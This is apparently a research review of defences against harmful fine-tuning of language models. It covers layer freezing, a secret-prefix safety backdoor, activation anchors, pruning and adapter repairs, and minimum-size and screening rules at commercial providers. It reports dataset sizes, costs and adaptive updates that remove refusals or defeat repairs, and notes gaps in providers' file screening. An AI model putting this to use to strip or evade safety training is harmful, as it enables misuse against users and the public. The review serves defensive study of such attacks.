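Freezing lowered the unsafe rate on every model, while freezing the same number of layers elsewhere barely lowered it. The two measures give different results because many answers from the frozen models neither refuse nor help someone who means harm. When asked for a program to steal a company's data, for example, the frozen Llama repeated the request and added that this would be illegal and unethical. Across the six models, such safe non-refusals rose from 7 to 30 percent of all answers. Two-thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning, and nearly all were fluent, so incoherence does not explain the drop in unsafe answers.

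The unsafe rate is arguably the better guide for a provider, whose main concern is whether the customer gets harmful help. By that measure, freezing made a real difference to OLMo 2 13B but very little to Llama. Even in the best single run, 23 percent of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with none before training.

### Five harmful examples, or five in a hundred

Freezing preserved refusal much better when there were fewer harmful examples. The number needed to break an unprotected model's refusal varies, so Lee and colleagues compared the models at different numbers of harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests the models refused.

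| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

With this few harmful examples, it matters which layers are frozen. Llama and OLMo 2 7B kept nearly all their refusals when the located layers were frozen and lost most of them when other layers were frozen instead. Tulu 3 and Qwen kept some. Yi's result is hard to interpret because freezing the layers at either end of the model preserved its refusals. The sixth model, OLMo 2 13B, is not included because it kept refusing after training on 5 or 10 harmful examples, even with nothing frozen.

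The range in which freezing works can be narrow. On Llama it still held at 10 harmful examples and had collapsed by 25.

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on mixed files, because few honest customers would upload only harmful examples. Each file had 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task.

| Harmful share of the file | Refusals, nothing frozen | Refusals, layers 0–17 frozen | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, layers 0–17 frozen |
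|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 82–98% | 42–66% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data is harmful, a model with frozen safety layers refuses most harmful requests, while an unrestricted model answers most of them. Freezing also only slightly limits how well the model learns the customer's task. Lee and colleagues tested each model on correct answers it had not trained on, with a lower score meaning that the model gave those answers a higher probability. The original model scored 1.94, the frozen one 1.52 to 1.56 and the unrestricted one 1.44 to 1.53, so the frozen model had learned most of the task.

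### The published bands under harmful data

Lee and colleagues chose their own layers to freeze, so their results might not carry over to SPPFT. They therefore also tested the exact bands that Li and colleagues published, on the same four models and with full-weight training, using 100 harmful examples and nothing else. These are the shares of harmful requests refused:

| Model | Frozen band | Before training | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Equally wide band frozen elsewhere |
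|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the located layers noticeably helped only Gemma, and in one of Gemma's three runs, freezing an equally wide band elsewhere in the model worked better. SPPFT therefore offers almost no protection against fine-tuning on a file of 100 harmful examples, and which band is frozen hardly matters.

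Lee and colleagues incorrectly explain the contrast with the original results by saying that Li and colleagues evaluated SPPFT on backdoor or ordinary data. Li and colleagues also mixed 50, 100 or 200 openly harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones, and with 100 of them the frozen Llama-2 answered only 25.6 percent of harmful questions. The two papers therefore report very different results for the same model with the same frozen band and number of harmful examples.

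The most likely reason is that the 1,000 ordinary examples may dilute the effect of the harmful ones. Consistent with this, Llama-2 also retained more of its refusal behavior after training on the mixed file when no layers were frozen. But the two groups also used different harmful examples and scored answers differently, which could explain the result too.

The two papers' results agree fairly well when their mixed files are compared by the share of harmful examples instead of the number. In the three mixed files that Li and colleagues used, freezing worked well at about 5 percent harmful, partly at about 9 percent and poorly at about 17 percent. In the other paper, freezing on Llama-3.1 worked at 5 percent and mostly failed at 15 percent.

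The results do not show whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the file matters more when most of the data is ordinary, because the two rise together in the mixed files of both papers. The share cannot be all that matters, since freezing preserved refusal in Llama-3.1 with 10 examples but failed with 25 when every example in the file was harmful. The distinction matters for a customer who uploads 2,000 logged conversations, of which 5 percent, or 100, are harmful. Freezing should protect this customer's model if the share decides the outcome, but it may fail if the number does. An experiment could separate the two by holding the share at 5 percent and making the file larger.

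### Accidents, attackers and the missing test

Defenders of freezing can accept nearly all of this. They propose it for a service that already screens files, where a hundred openly harmful examples should never reach training. The service would still train on ordinary data, data that make the model too compliant, and the occasional harmful example that screening misses. Lee and colleagues used only openly harmful examples, alone or mixed with an ordinary task, so their findings don't contradict the good results Li and colleagues got with the other kinds of data. Lee and colleagues also agree that freezing can protect a customer whose data is accidentally a few percent harmful.

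This is a good reply for customers who weaken refusal by accident. Freezing the layers would help both the school-app company from the introduction and a customer with a few dangerous conversations in its logs, because it has to work only on the data they happen to have.

This reply is weaker when customers mean harm, because they choose what share of the file is harmful. Freezing then protects the model only if screening keeps the number of harmful examples below the number at which freezing fails. On Llama-3.1, that number is between 10 and 25 in a file containing only harmful examples. A screening tool that catches most harmful examples in a large file could still miss that many.

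How far this applies to commercial services is uncertain. The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-14B, and providers host much larger ones. A larger model might tolerate more harmful examples before freezing fails, or it might offer more ways around the frozen layers. Lee and colleagues also drew all their harmful examples from one dataset and never used more than 100. They tested only plain training on these examples, so an attacker who designed a file specifically to defeat freezing might need fewer examples.

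A provider could settle much of this by letting outside testers submit jobs to its real service with file screening on, and telling them which layers are frozen. The testers would need to report the number and share of harmful examples at which refusal fails, the rates of refusals and unsafe answers, and the result of freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model. If refusal held for every file that passed screening, freezing would be useful even against malicious customers. If refusal failed on such files, the provider could still freeze layers to protect honest customers, but it would need another safeguard against malicious ones.

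## Limiting, counterbalancing or repairing the weight update

Layer freezing limits where training can change a model, but the damage to safety can shift to the layers that remain trainable. A provider can instead leave every layer trainable and control the weight update as a whole, without needing to know which layers are responsible for refusal.

Before training, the provider can add its own examples to the customer's file to counterbalance harmful ones. During training, it can add a term to the objective that limits how the model changes. After training, it can remove part of the update or retrain part of the model. A provider would normally apply such measures to every job, so the drawbacks for honest customers matter as much as the effect on refusal.

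### Safety examples tied to a secret prefix

The simplest way to counterbalance the weight update is to add safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, to the training data, but this takes many examples. In *BackdoorAlign* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, and the model still answered 34.9 percent of harmful test questions. They needed 300 safety examples to reduce this to 4.7 percent.

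Their own method, Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, gets a similar result from 11. It borrows an idea from backdoor attacks, in which a few training examples teach a model to behave differently whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. Here the provider plants the trigger, and the behaviour is refusal:

1. The provider generates a secret prefix z of 150 random tokens.
2. It puts z in front of the system prompt of each safety example.
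3. It trains the model on the customer's examples and the safety examples together.
4. When the finished model is in use, it puts z in front of the system prompt of every request.

The training objective is ordinary fine-tuning with a second sum for the safety examples:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ −log p(aⱼ | z + sⱼ, uⱼ; θ)

The first sum runs over the customer's examples and the second over the provider's, and z + sⱼ is the system prompt with the prefix attached. The customer's harmful examples never contain z, so the model can fit both sums by complying with harmful requests when the prefix is absent and refusing them when it is present. Users only get the version with the prefix.

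Wang and colleagues argue that such a model still answers harmless requests because the original model already answers them and refuses harmful ones. Eleven examples are enough to tie the existing refusals to z, but too few to teach the model to refuse harmless questions.

The method was tested with 100 harmful examples and no ordinary ones. The harmful rate here is the share of 275 harmful questions that the model answered without a refusal phrase.

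| Model | Before training | No safeguard | 11 safety examples, no prefix | 11 safety examples with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

SPPFT preserved almost no refusals in the same Llama-2 model after 100 harmful examples. The harmful examples and the scoring differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The prefix method also worked with LoRA, where the harmful rate fell from 95.3 to 2.9 percent. When Wang and colleagues queried the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 without the prefix, it answered 26.2 percent of the questions, so the prefix provides much of the protection.

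The choice of safety examples also matters. The 11 questions covered the test's 11 categories of harm, one question for each. The harmful rate was 7.6 percent with 11 random questions from the same pool and 20.7 percent with questions written by a language model. Protection is probably weaker against kinds of harm that the safety examples leave out.

The safeguard only slightly reduces performance on honest customers' tasks. Wang and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 examples of a real task and scored the answers with Rouge-1, a measure much like Rouge-L. For summaries of conversations, the safeguard cut the harmful rate from 72.0 to 10.6 percent, while the task score fell from 0.48 to 0.46. For database queries, the harmful rate fell from 55.6 to 6.9 percent and the task score from 0.95 to 0.91. Each training epoch took about 18 seconds instead of 16. The provider also has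 to process 150 extra tokens with every request.

The method depends on keeping the prefix secret. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens because customers might guess a meaningful prompt and train against it. Meaningful prompts also worked slightly less well, with harmfulness rates above 7 percent.

### Anchoring the last vector

A provider can also limit the update during training. Lisa, which SPPFT outperformed in tests by Li and colleagues, alternates between training on the provider's safety data and the customer's data. It penalises the distance the weights move between switches, on the assumption that a model close to the original will still refuse harmful requests.

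*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that keeping the weight update small preserves refusal. In one experiment, a model was trained on harmful examples with a penalty on distance from the original weights. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmful rate rose from 8 to 73 percent, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Harmless training without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2, so a small update can evidently remove refusal even when a larger one is harmless.

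They propose limiting the model's last vector instead. After the final layer, the model scores each possible next token t by a simple product:

score(t) = h · wₜ

Here h is the vector at the last position of the text and wₜ is a fixed vector for token t. However the weights inside the model change, they can affect the next token only through h. Before the job starts, the provider runs a few harmful questions, called anchors, through the original model and stores h for each. At every training step it computes these vectors again and adds a penalty for any movement:

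total loss = task loss + λ · average over anchors of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

For anchor question x, h₀(x) is the stored vector, h(x) is the current one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lu and colleagues used eight anchors and λ = 50, which increased training compute by about 7 percent.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 20 epochs on four tasks. Harmful examples made up 10 percent of each training file. A classifier judged the model's answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

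| Task | Harmful rate, no safeguard | Harmful rate, Lisa | Harmful rate, anchors | Task score, no safeguard | Task score, Lisa | Task score, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 67.8% | 52.5% | 5.8% | 94.6 | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 69.7% | 58.7% | 5.1% | 91.0 | 89.6 | 90.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.1% | 40.4% | 5.6% | 82.8 | 72.2 | 82.6 |
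| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 6.2% | 43.9 | 37.9 | 45.8 |

The anchors still worked at proportions of harmful data where freezing had failed. When 30 percent of the 1,000 examples in a file were harmful, the harmful rate was 7.3 percent on Llama, 6.2 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 percent on Gemma-1.1-7B. The penalty strength λ needs only rough tuning. Values from 10 to 100 worked, while 200 began to reduce accuracy on the customer's task.

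Another experiment fits the finding that damage moves to other layers when a provider freezes some of them. Lu and colleagues applied the same penalty to one earlier layer at a time. The harmful rate was 76.8 percent with the penalty at layer 2 and still 55.9 percent at layer 30. It dropped to 5.8 percent only when the penalty was at layer 32, the last layer. Changes in later layers can undo the protection from a penalty on an earlier one, but no layers come after layer 32.

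Even a single anchor reduced the harmful rate to about 6 percent. Lu and colleagues found that the vectors of other harmful questions were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless inputs. Holding one point in place may therefore hold nearby points too. But the harmless inputs were sentences from film reviews, which don't resemble harmful questions. A harmless question such as "How to kill time?" might be much closer to the anchor, and none of the four tasks measures whether the model starts refusing such questions.

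The penalty also covers only the vector from which the model picks the first token of its answer. In experiments the rest of the answer stayed safe too, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In the hardest test, half of the harmful examples taught the model to comply only when a hidden trigger was present. With the trigger, the harmful rate was 65.7 percent without a safeguard and 4.7 percent with the anchors. However, the test didn't use examples designed to get past the anchors.

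### Pruning weights or retraining two layers

A provider that repairs the model afterwards can leave the training process alone. Antidote does this by pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. The provider runs a set of harmful examples through the finished model and scores each weight with a measure called Wanda:

importance(w) = |w| · ‖x‖

The vector x contains the inputs that the weight w receives. A large weight with large inputs contributes a lot to the harmful answers, so the provider sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The procedure does not depend on the customer's settings. Its drawback is that these weights may also contribute to the customer's task.

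*SLDR* describes a repair that adds to the model instead. The provider first repeats the scaling test of Li and colleagues on each layer of the original model, once making the layer stronger and once weaker:

κ = (refusals when stronger − refusals when weaker) / α

Here α is the size of the change, either 0.1 or 0.2, and the provider keeps the larger result. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 has the highest score, +200, and the adjacent layer 12 has the lowest, −185. A score of +200 at α = 0.1 means 20 more refusals with the layer strengthened than with it weakened. Layers 8 and 12 have strongly negative scores, although both lie in the band that Li and colleagues would freeze in the closely related Llama-3. So a band that strengthens refusal as a whole may contain layers that weaken it.

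After the customer's job, the provider trains a small LoRA adapter on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers only, using 100 harmful questions with safe answers. It then switches the adapter on only for requests that look harmful. To decide, it takes the request's vector r at the highest-scoring layer and compares it with N harmful and N harmless reference requests:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ [cos(r, harmfulᵢ) − cos(r, harmlessᵢ)]

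The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If S is above zero, the request is more like the harmful references, and the repaired model answers it. Otherwise the customer's model answers without the adapter.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on film-review sentiment, averaged over files with between 0 and 20 percent harmful examples.

| Method | Harmful rate | Task accuracy |
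|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 11.5% | 92.4% |
| Lisa | 1.7% | 74.2% |
| Antidote | 1.5% | 84.9% |
| SLDR | 0.1% | 92.3% |

Antidote reduced accuracy even more on news topics, from 83.0 to 71.5 percent, while SLDR kept it at 83 percent. On Mistral-7B, whose refusals declined far more during training, SLDR cut the rate of harmful responses from 49.4 to 0.1 percent.

The figures for Lisa show that such results carry over poorly between papers. With the same model, task and share of harmful data, Lisa left a harmful rate of 1.9 percent and an accuracy of 74.5 percent in these tests, but 52.5 and 94.3 percent in those of Lu and colleagues. Even without a safeguard, the harmful rates differed, at 11.4 percent in these tests and 67.8 percent in Lu and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different classifiers, batch sizes and adapter settings, any of which could have affected the results. We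 therefore can't rank the two papers' methods by comparing their harmful rates, and the lead each group reports for its own method may partly reflect the set-up it chose.

Most of the benefit seems to come from retraining on 100 refusals rather than from the careful choice of layers. On Mistral, training the adapter on layers other than the selected ones raised the harmful rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the rate from 0.2 to 0.9 percent, but the rate without a safeguard was only 3.2 percent.

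Switching the adapter on selectively matters more to the customer. Accuracy on news topics was 84.3 percent with selective use and 72.7 percent when the adapter was on for every request. The harmful rate was slightly lower with the adapter always on, at 0.1 percent compared with 0.3 percent.

Selective use is possible because a damaged model's vectors still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although the dividing line moves. When Lee and colleagues kept the cut-off from the original model, their classifier was at most 60 percent accurate in 49 of 72 comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. SLDR avoids reusing an old cut-off by computing its reference vectors on the repaired model. SLDR did little against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal. On two known kinds, the rates of harmful responses were 61.5 and 15.5 percent, compared with 66.8 and 18.2 percent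 without a safeguard.

### Removing the strongest directions of the update

Lee and colleagues tried a repair that needs no harmful examples at all, only the weights before and after training. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix of the update into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is a direction in which training changed the matrix, and σ is its strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The adapters in this study had rank 16, so each matrix had at most 16 pieces. The provider subtracts the first two and keeps the rest.

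This worked very well at first. Lee and colleagues trained four models on 5 to 100 harmful examples for three epochs, with adapters only in the attention matrices. Wherever training had removed refusal, subtracting the top two directions restored the refusal rate to between 76 and 100 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and to 100 percent on Tulu 3, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Subtracting two random directions never raised the rate above 26 percent, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because random directions carry less of the update, so subtracting them undoes less of the training. The repair did not make the models overcautious. A set of 12 repaired models refused fewer than 1 percent of questions that sounded alarming but were harmless.

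Two ordinary changes to the training made the repair much less effective on Llama. Lee and colleagues measured relative repair, the refusal rate after repair divided by the original model's rate. It was 0.99 in the first set-up, fell to 0.74 with adapters in all seven matrices of each layer instead of four, and fell further, to 0.35, with eight epochs instead of three. The table shows the decline with adapters in all seven matrices and 100 harmful examples.

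| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals after repair | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

Neither change is an attack on the repair. OpenAI lets customers choose the number of epochs, and a customer might choose eight simply so that the model learns the task better. An update trained specifically to defeat the repair succeeded completely.

A provider could use an unreliable repair if it could tell when the repair had failed. Lee and colleagues therefore built a detector that computes a warning score from the strengths of an update's directions. They set its threshold on 75 harmless jobs, of which it wrongly flagged 3, or 4 percent. At that threshold, it caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs, and 10 of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training. In the hypothetical service with 10,000 jobs a month, a 4 percent false positive rate would mean about 400 flags on harmless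 jobs.

It is hard to determine how much the customer loses from the repair. Lee and colleagues also tried it on models trained on mixed files like those in their freezing tests. Subtracting four directions restored refusal to at least 98 percent in all nine runs. Some runs needed only one or two, but the researchers could not tell how many from the strengths of the directions.

With the smallest number that worked, the models kept 98 percent of the improvement in the probability they gave to correct answers, but only 28 percent of the improvement in Rouge-L, which scores the answers themselves. The second figure is more worrying because the customer uses the answers.

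### Safe LoRA and the matched-shrinkage control

Safe LoRA, a method from 2024, chooses what to remove by looking at what safety training originally changed. The provider subtracts the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned chat model:

V = W(aligned) − W(base)

The directions in which V is large are those that alignment changed most. In the version that Lee and colleagues built, the provider uses V to make a filter for each matrix:

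C = VVᵀ / σ₁(V)²

Multiplying the customer's update D by C keeps the part of D that lies along V's strongest direction and shrinks the rest. The provider does this only if the filter would change the update's direction enough. It measures that with a similarity test and replaces D by CD when the result is below a threshold τ:

⟨D, CD⟩ / (‖D‖ · ‖CD‖) < τ

Suppose an update has equal parts along two directions, and C keeps all of the first and a tenth of the second. The similarity is then about 0.77. With τ = 0.7, the provider leaves the update unchanged. With τ = 0.9, it applies C, which removes nine-tenths of the second part.

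On Llama-3.1-8B, refusal returned reliably only at τ = 1, where the provider filters every matrix. This left just 8 to 17 percent of the update by size, so the model was close to the original, which refused. Perhaps any method that shrinks the update this much would restore refusal, and the elaborate filter adds nothing.

Matched shrinkage controls for that possibility. Lee and colleagues multiplied each matrix of the original update by ‖CD‖/‖D‖, which gave it the same norm as the filtered matrix without changing its direction. Any difference between the two results must therefore come from the direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused after repair.

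| Update | Filtered with C | Matched shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all seven matrices, five epochs | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Adapters in attention matrices, three epochs | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Trained to defeat top-two removal | 92–98% | 92–98% |

The filter clearly does more than shrink the ordinary updates, but it does no better than shrinking on updates trained against top-two removal. It still restored refusal in those runs, but the recovery cannot be attributed to its use of alignment directions.

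The experiment didn't test whether the filter damages useful fine-tuning, because all these updates came from harmful examples alone. An honest customer whose update shrank by more than four-fifths might well lose much of what they had paid for, and the provider would need to measure that before using τ = 1 on every job.

### Attackers who know the defence

Top-two removal had excellent results until Lee and colleagues tested it with updates trained to defeat it. The other methods' good results come from easier tests. Wang and colleagues took both of their attacks from earlier work by Qi and colleagues, so neither targeted the secret prefix. The hidden-trigger test of the anchors came from general research on backdoors, and the tests of *SLDR* used standard harmful examples mixed into ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues also tested their version of Safe LoRA with specially trained updates,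 but they had trained those updates to defeat a different repair.

The easier tests are good evidence of how well a defense handles accidentally contaminated files, and the secret prefix and the anchors both did well on them with few downsides. The record of top-two removal is a reason to wait for targeted tests before relying on any of these defenses against malicious customers.

The experiments also don't show whether any commercial provider uses these methods. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-3.5 Turbo as customers of OpenAI's API, so OpenAI didn't have to adopt it. A provider could add safety examples, anchors or a repair to every job without telling customers.

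## Small training sets as a warning sign

A minimum-sample threshold requires only a count of the examples in the customer's file, whereas layer freezing and repairs to the weight update require detailed work on each base model.

Small fine-tuning jobs look suspicious because published attacks needed little data. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 10 harmful examples, and Lee and colleagues removed nearly all of Llama-3.1's with five. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, on 340 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then tested it on 59 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

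The original GPT-4 gave useful help with four of the 59 requests, or 6.8 percent. Three of those four were borderline cases, such as a request for an article promoting gambling. The fine-tuned model helped with 94.9 percent. Its general abilities barely changed, with an MMLU score of 0.813, compared with 0.820 for the original. Zhan and colleagues also trained GPT-4 on random subsets of the 340 examples. About 30 examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers close to 100 percent, although more of the answers then included a warning against the act.

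Counting examples is also free and instant, and nobody has to read the customer's data. File screening can miss a harmful example that looks harmless, but rewording the examples does not change their number. Microsoft tells customers that they need hundreds to thousands of examples to teach a model a new skill, so a provider could argue that honest customers would lose little from a threshold, since a job with 20 examples is rarely worth much to them.

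### Four rules that count different things

Four different rules could each be described as "watch out for small or suspicious files". In what follows, n is the number of examples in a file, h is the number of harmful examples (the harmful dose), and h/n is the harmful share.

- With a minimum job size, the provider refuses every job where n is below a fixed number.
- With review of small jobs, a person or a stricter automatic check examines those files, and the job goes ahead if nothing is wrong.
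- With a limit on the harmful dose, the provider refuses a job where h is too high, whatever the size of the file.
- With a limit on the harmful share, it refuses a job where h/n is too high.

The two size rules need only n, which the provider knows exactly, but the dose and share limits need h, which it has to estimate by screening the file. The invented files below show how much the rules' results can differ even if screening finds every harmful example. The size rules apply to files with fewer than 100 examples, the dose limit is 20 harmful examples and the share limit is 5 percent.

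| File | Examples | Harmful dose | Harmful share | Size rules | Dose limit | Share limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a company's house style | 40 | 0 | 0% | flagged | accepted | accepted |
| Harmful examples only | 10 | 10 | 100% | flagged | accepted | flagged |
| Logs with some harmful conversations | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | accepted | flagged | accepted |
| Logs with more harmful conversations | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | accepted | flagged | flagged |

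The size rules flag the only harmless file and accept both sets of contaminated logs. The dose limit accepts the file of 10 harmful examples, although Qi and colleagues found that 10 were enough to undo a model's safety training. The share limit accepts 80 harmful conversations because the customer's many harmless ones keep the harmful share low.

### The minimums that providers document

All four large providers publish advice on how many examples to use, and some enforce a minimum. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. If 50 good examples make no difference, it advises customers to rethink the task or the prompt before adding more.

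Microsoft describes 10 training examples as the minimum "for the pipeline to run". It recommends far more because a model trained on too few examples may overfit, meaning it memorises them and does badly on anything else. In newer guidance, it describes a suitable dataset as a few hundred to a few thousand high-quality examples.

Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* recommends starting with 100 examples and prioritizing quality far above quantity. It states no minimum, though an earlier version required at least 16 examples. The companion guide, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for the best results.

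Amazon's requirements vary most. For the company's own Nova 2 models, *Preparing data for SFT on Amazon Nova 2*, from its cloud business AWS, sets a minimum of 8 examples and a maximum of 20,000. AWS recommends at least 200 for each task the model should learn. For other models, AWS's *Model requirements for training and validation datasets* lists minimums of 5, 32, 100 or 1,000 records. The minimums of 5 and 1,000 both apply to training on images, and the minimum of 100 counts training and validation records together.

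| Provider | Documented minimum | Recommended number | Reason given for the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | start with 50 | improvements appear with 50 to 100 |
| Microsoft | 10 | hundreds to thousands | too few examples lead to overfitting |
| Google Cloud | none in the current guide | start with 100 | best results |
| AWS, Nova 2 | 8 | at least 200 per task | the number needed depends on the task |

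None of the four companies gives security as a reason when stating its minimum. The stated reasons all concern how well the model learns or whether the training software can run. A provider could still use job size as a warning sign without documenting it.

The published minimums would also be poor security measures. OpenAI and Microsoft accept training files as small as the smallest one that Qi and colleagues used, and AWS accepts slightly smaller ones for Nova 2. To exclude most of the small sets in published attacks, a provider would need a minimum closer to 100 examples. OpenAI advises customers to start with 50, so customers who followed that advice would fall below the minimum.

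### How providers screen the contents of a file

Limiting the amount or share of harmful data depends on screening the training files, and the major providers only partly disclose how they do this. Microsoft checks training data on Azure for four kinds of content: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. These are fewer than the 11 prohibited uses that Qi and colleagues tested. Microsoft does not say what severity level makes a job fail. Its default threshold for live prompts and answers is medium severity, but it does not say whether the check on training files uses the same one.

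OpenAI's rule is known mainly from an error message that customers have quoted on its developer forum. According to the message, the moderation system blocked the file because it contained "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or because it was an attempt to create outputs that do. "Too many" could refer to a number or a share, and the second reason might not depend on a count. The message suggests that OpenAI tolerates some violating examples but doesn't specify how many.

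Early outside tests found that this kind of screening stopped some harmful files but still let through data that made models more harmful. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) found that OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 correctly blocked openly harmful files and passed harmless ones, but training on the harmless data still raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. After Zhan and colleagues reported their own results to OpenAI, the company began filtering some harmful prompts, but their training examples still passed when they wrote their paper.

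Developers complain of the opposite error. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a file that OpenAI rejected for GPT-4.1 mini after accepting it for GPT-3.5. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged none. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes much the same experience, and the customer who posted it asks whether OpenAI adds up small risks across the whole file.

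Azure customers have made similar complaints. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reports that a fine-tuning job failed the check for violence even after he removed the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. His data included dialogue from films and television programmes. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reports that Azure rejected data for violence that her organisation needed to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.

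Nobody outside the companies can check these user reports because the files are private. The reports also come only from people who had a problem, so they cannot be used to estimate a false positive rate. A public moderation tool may apply a different standard from the check on training files, so a file that passes the public tool was not necessarily rejected in error.

In Ayala's case, Azure may have been right that the file contained violent text, but the job may still have been harmless, because training a classifier to label violent messages does not teach it to help with violence. A rule that counts violent examples could not distinguish this job from one that trains a model to give such help unless it also considered the answers the customer wanted.

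### Harmful doses in published experiments

A size threshold avoids these difficulties because it doesn't depend on the content. It is useful only to the extent that harmful jobs are usually small and ordinary jobs usually large. The table lists amounts of training data that reduced refusal in models with no added safeguard. Before this training, the models answered fewer than 7 percent of harmful requests or refused more than 90 percent of them.

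| Study | Model | Harmful dose | Other examples | After training | Fewer than 100 examples in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0 | 0–5% refused | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0 | 5–13% refused | yes |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 0 | 88.8% harmful | yes |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 | 0 | 50.0% harmful | yes |
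| Lee and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 0 | 10–18% refused | yes |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 30 | 0 | close to 100% harmful | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 95 | 0–10% refused | no |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 0 | 94.9% harmful | no |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | 50 | 1,000 | 26.0% harmful | no |
| Li and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 50 | 1,000 | 59.4% harmful | no |
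| Li and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 100 | 1,000 | 90.7% harmful | no |

These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. But they show that a small amount of harmful data is often enough to make a model unsafe, which is the assumption behind the threshold. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* adds little evidence for this because GPT-3.5's average harmfulness score was already very high before training. Ten harmful examples raised it from 4.33 to 4.85 out of 5.

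The inference that malicious fine-tuning jobs will be small because attacks can work with little data is much weaker. Researchers choose small training sets to show how little data an attack needs, so the size of those sets is not evidence of how large malicious customers' files are. Five of the 11 rows in the table involve at least 100 examples, and a rule that flagged only jobs with fewer than 100 would have missed them all.

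A larger minimum would not make attacks expensive either. Zhan and colleagues estimated that their whole procedure, from writing 340 examples to fine-tuning GPT-4, would cost less than $245, most of it for writing the prompts. Qi and colleagues paid far less, under 20 cents, to train on 10 examples, but a cost of $245 would deter few people who meant serious harm.

Dataset size also predicts accidental damage poorly. Wei and colleagues weakened Llama-2's refusals with 10 ordinary examples, and Li and colleagues weakened other models' refusals with 1,000. A customer with contaminated logs may upload thousands of conversations, well above any plausible minimum. A size threshold therefore works best against customers who intend harm but have not prepared for such a check.

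### Why a large job can carry enough harmful examples

Total size, harmful dose, harmful share and the number of training passes can each change while the others stay fixed. Training passes matter because a file of h harmful examples shows the model h × E harmful examples over E epochs. Here is the file of 10 harmful examples next to the 2,000 logged conversations from the earlier table, with five and three epochs as invented settings:

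| Quantity | Harmful examples only | Contaminated logs |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | 10 | 2,000 |
| Harmful dose | 10 | 80 |
| Harmful share | 100% | 4% |
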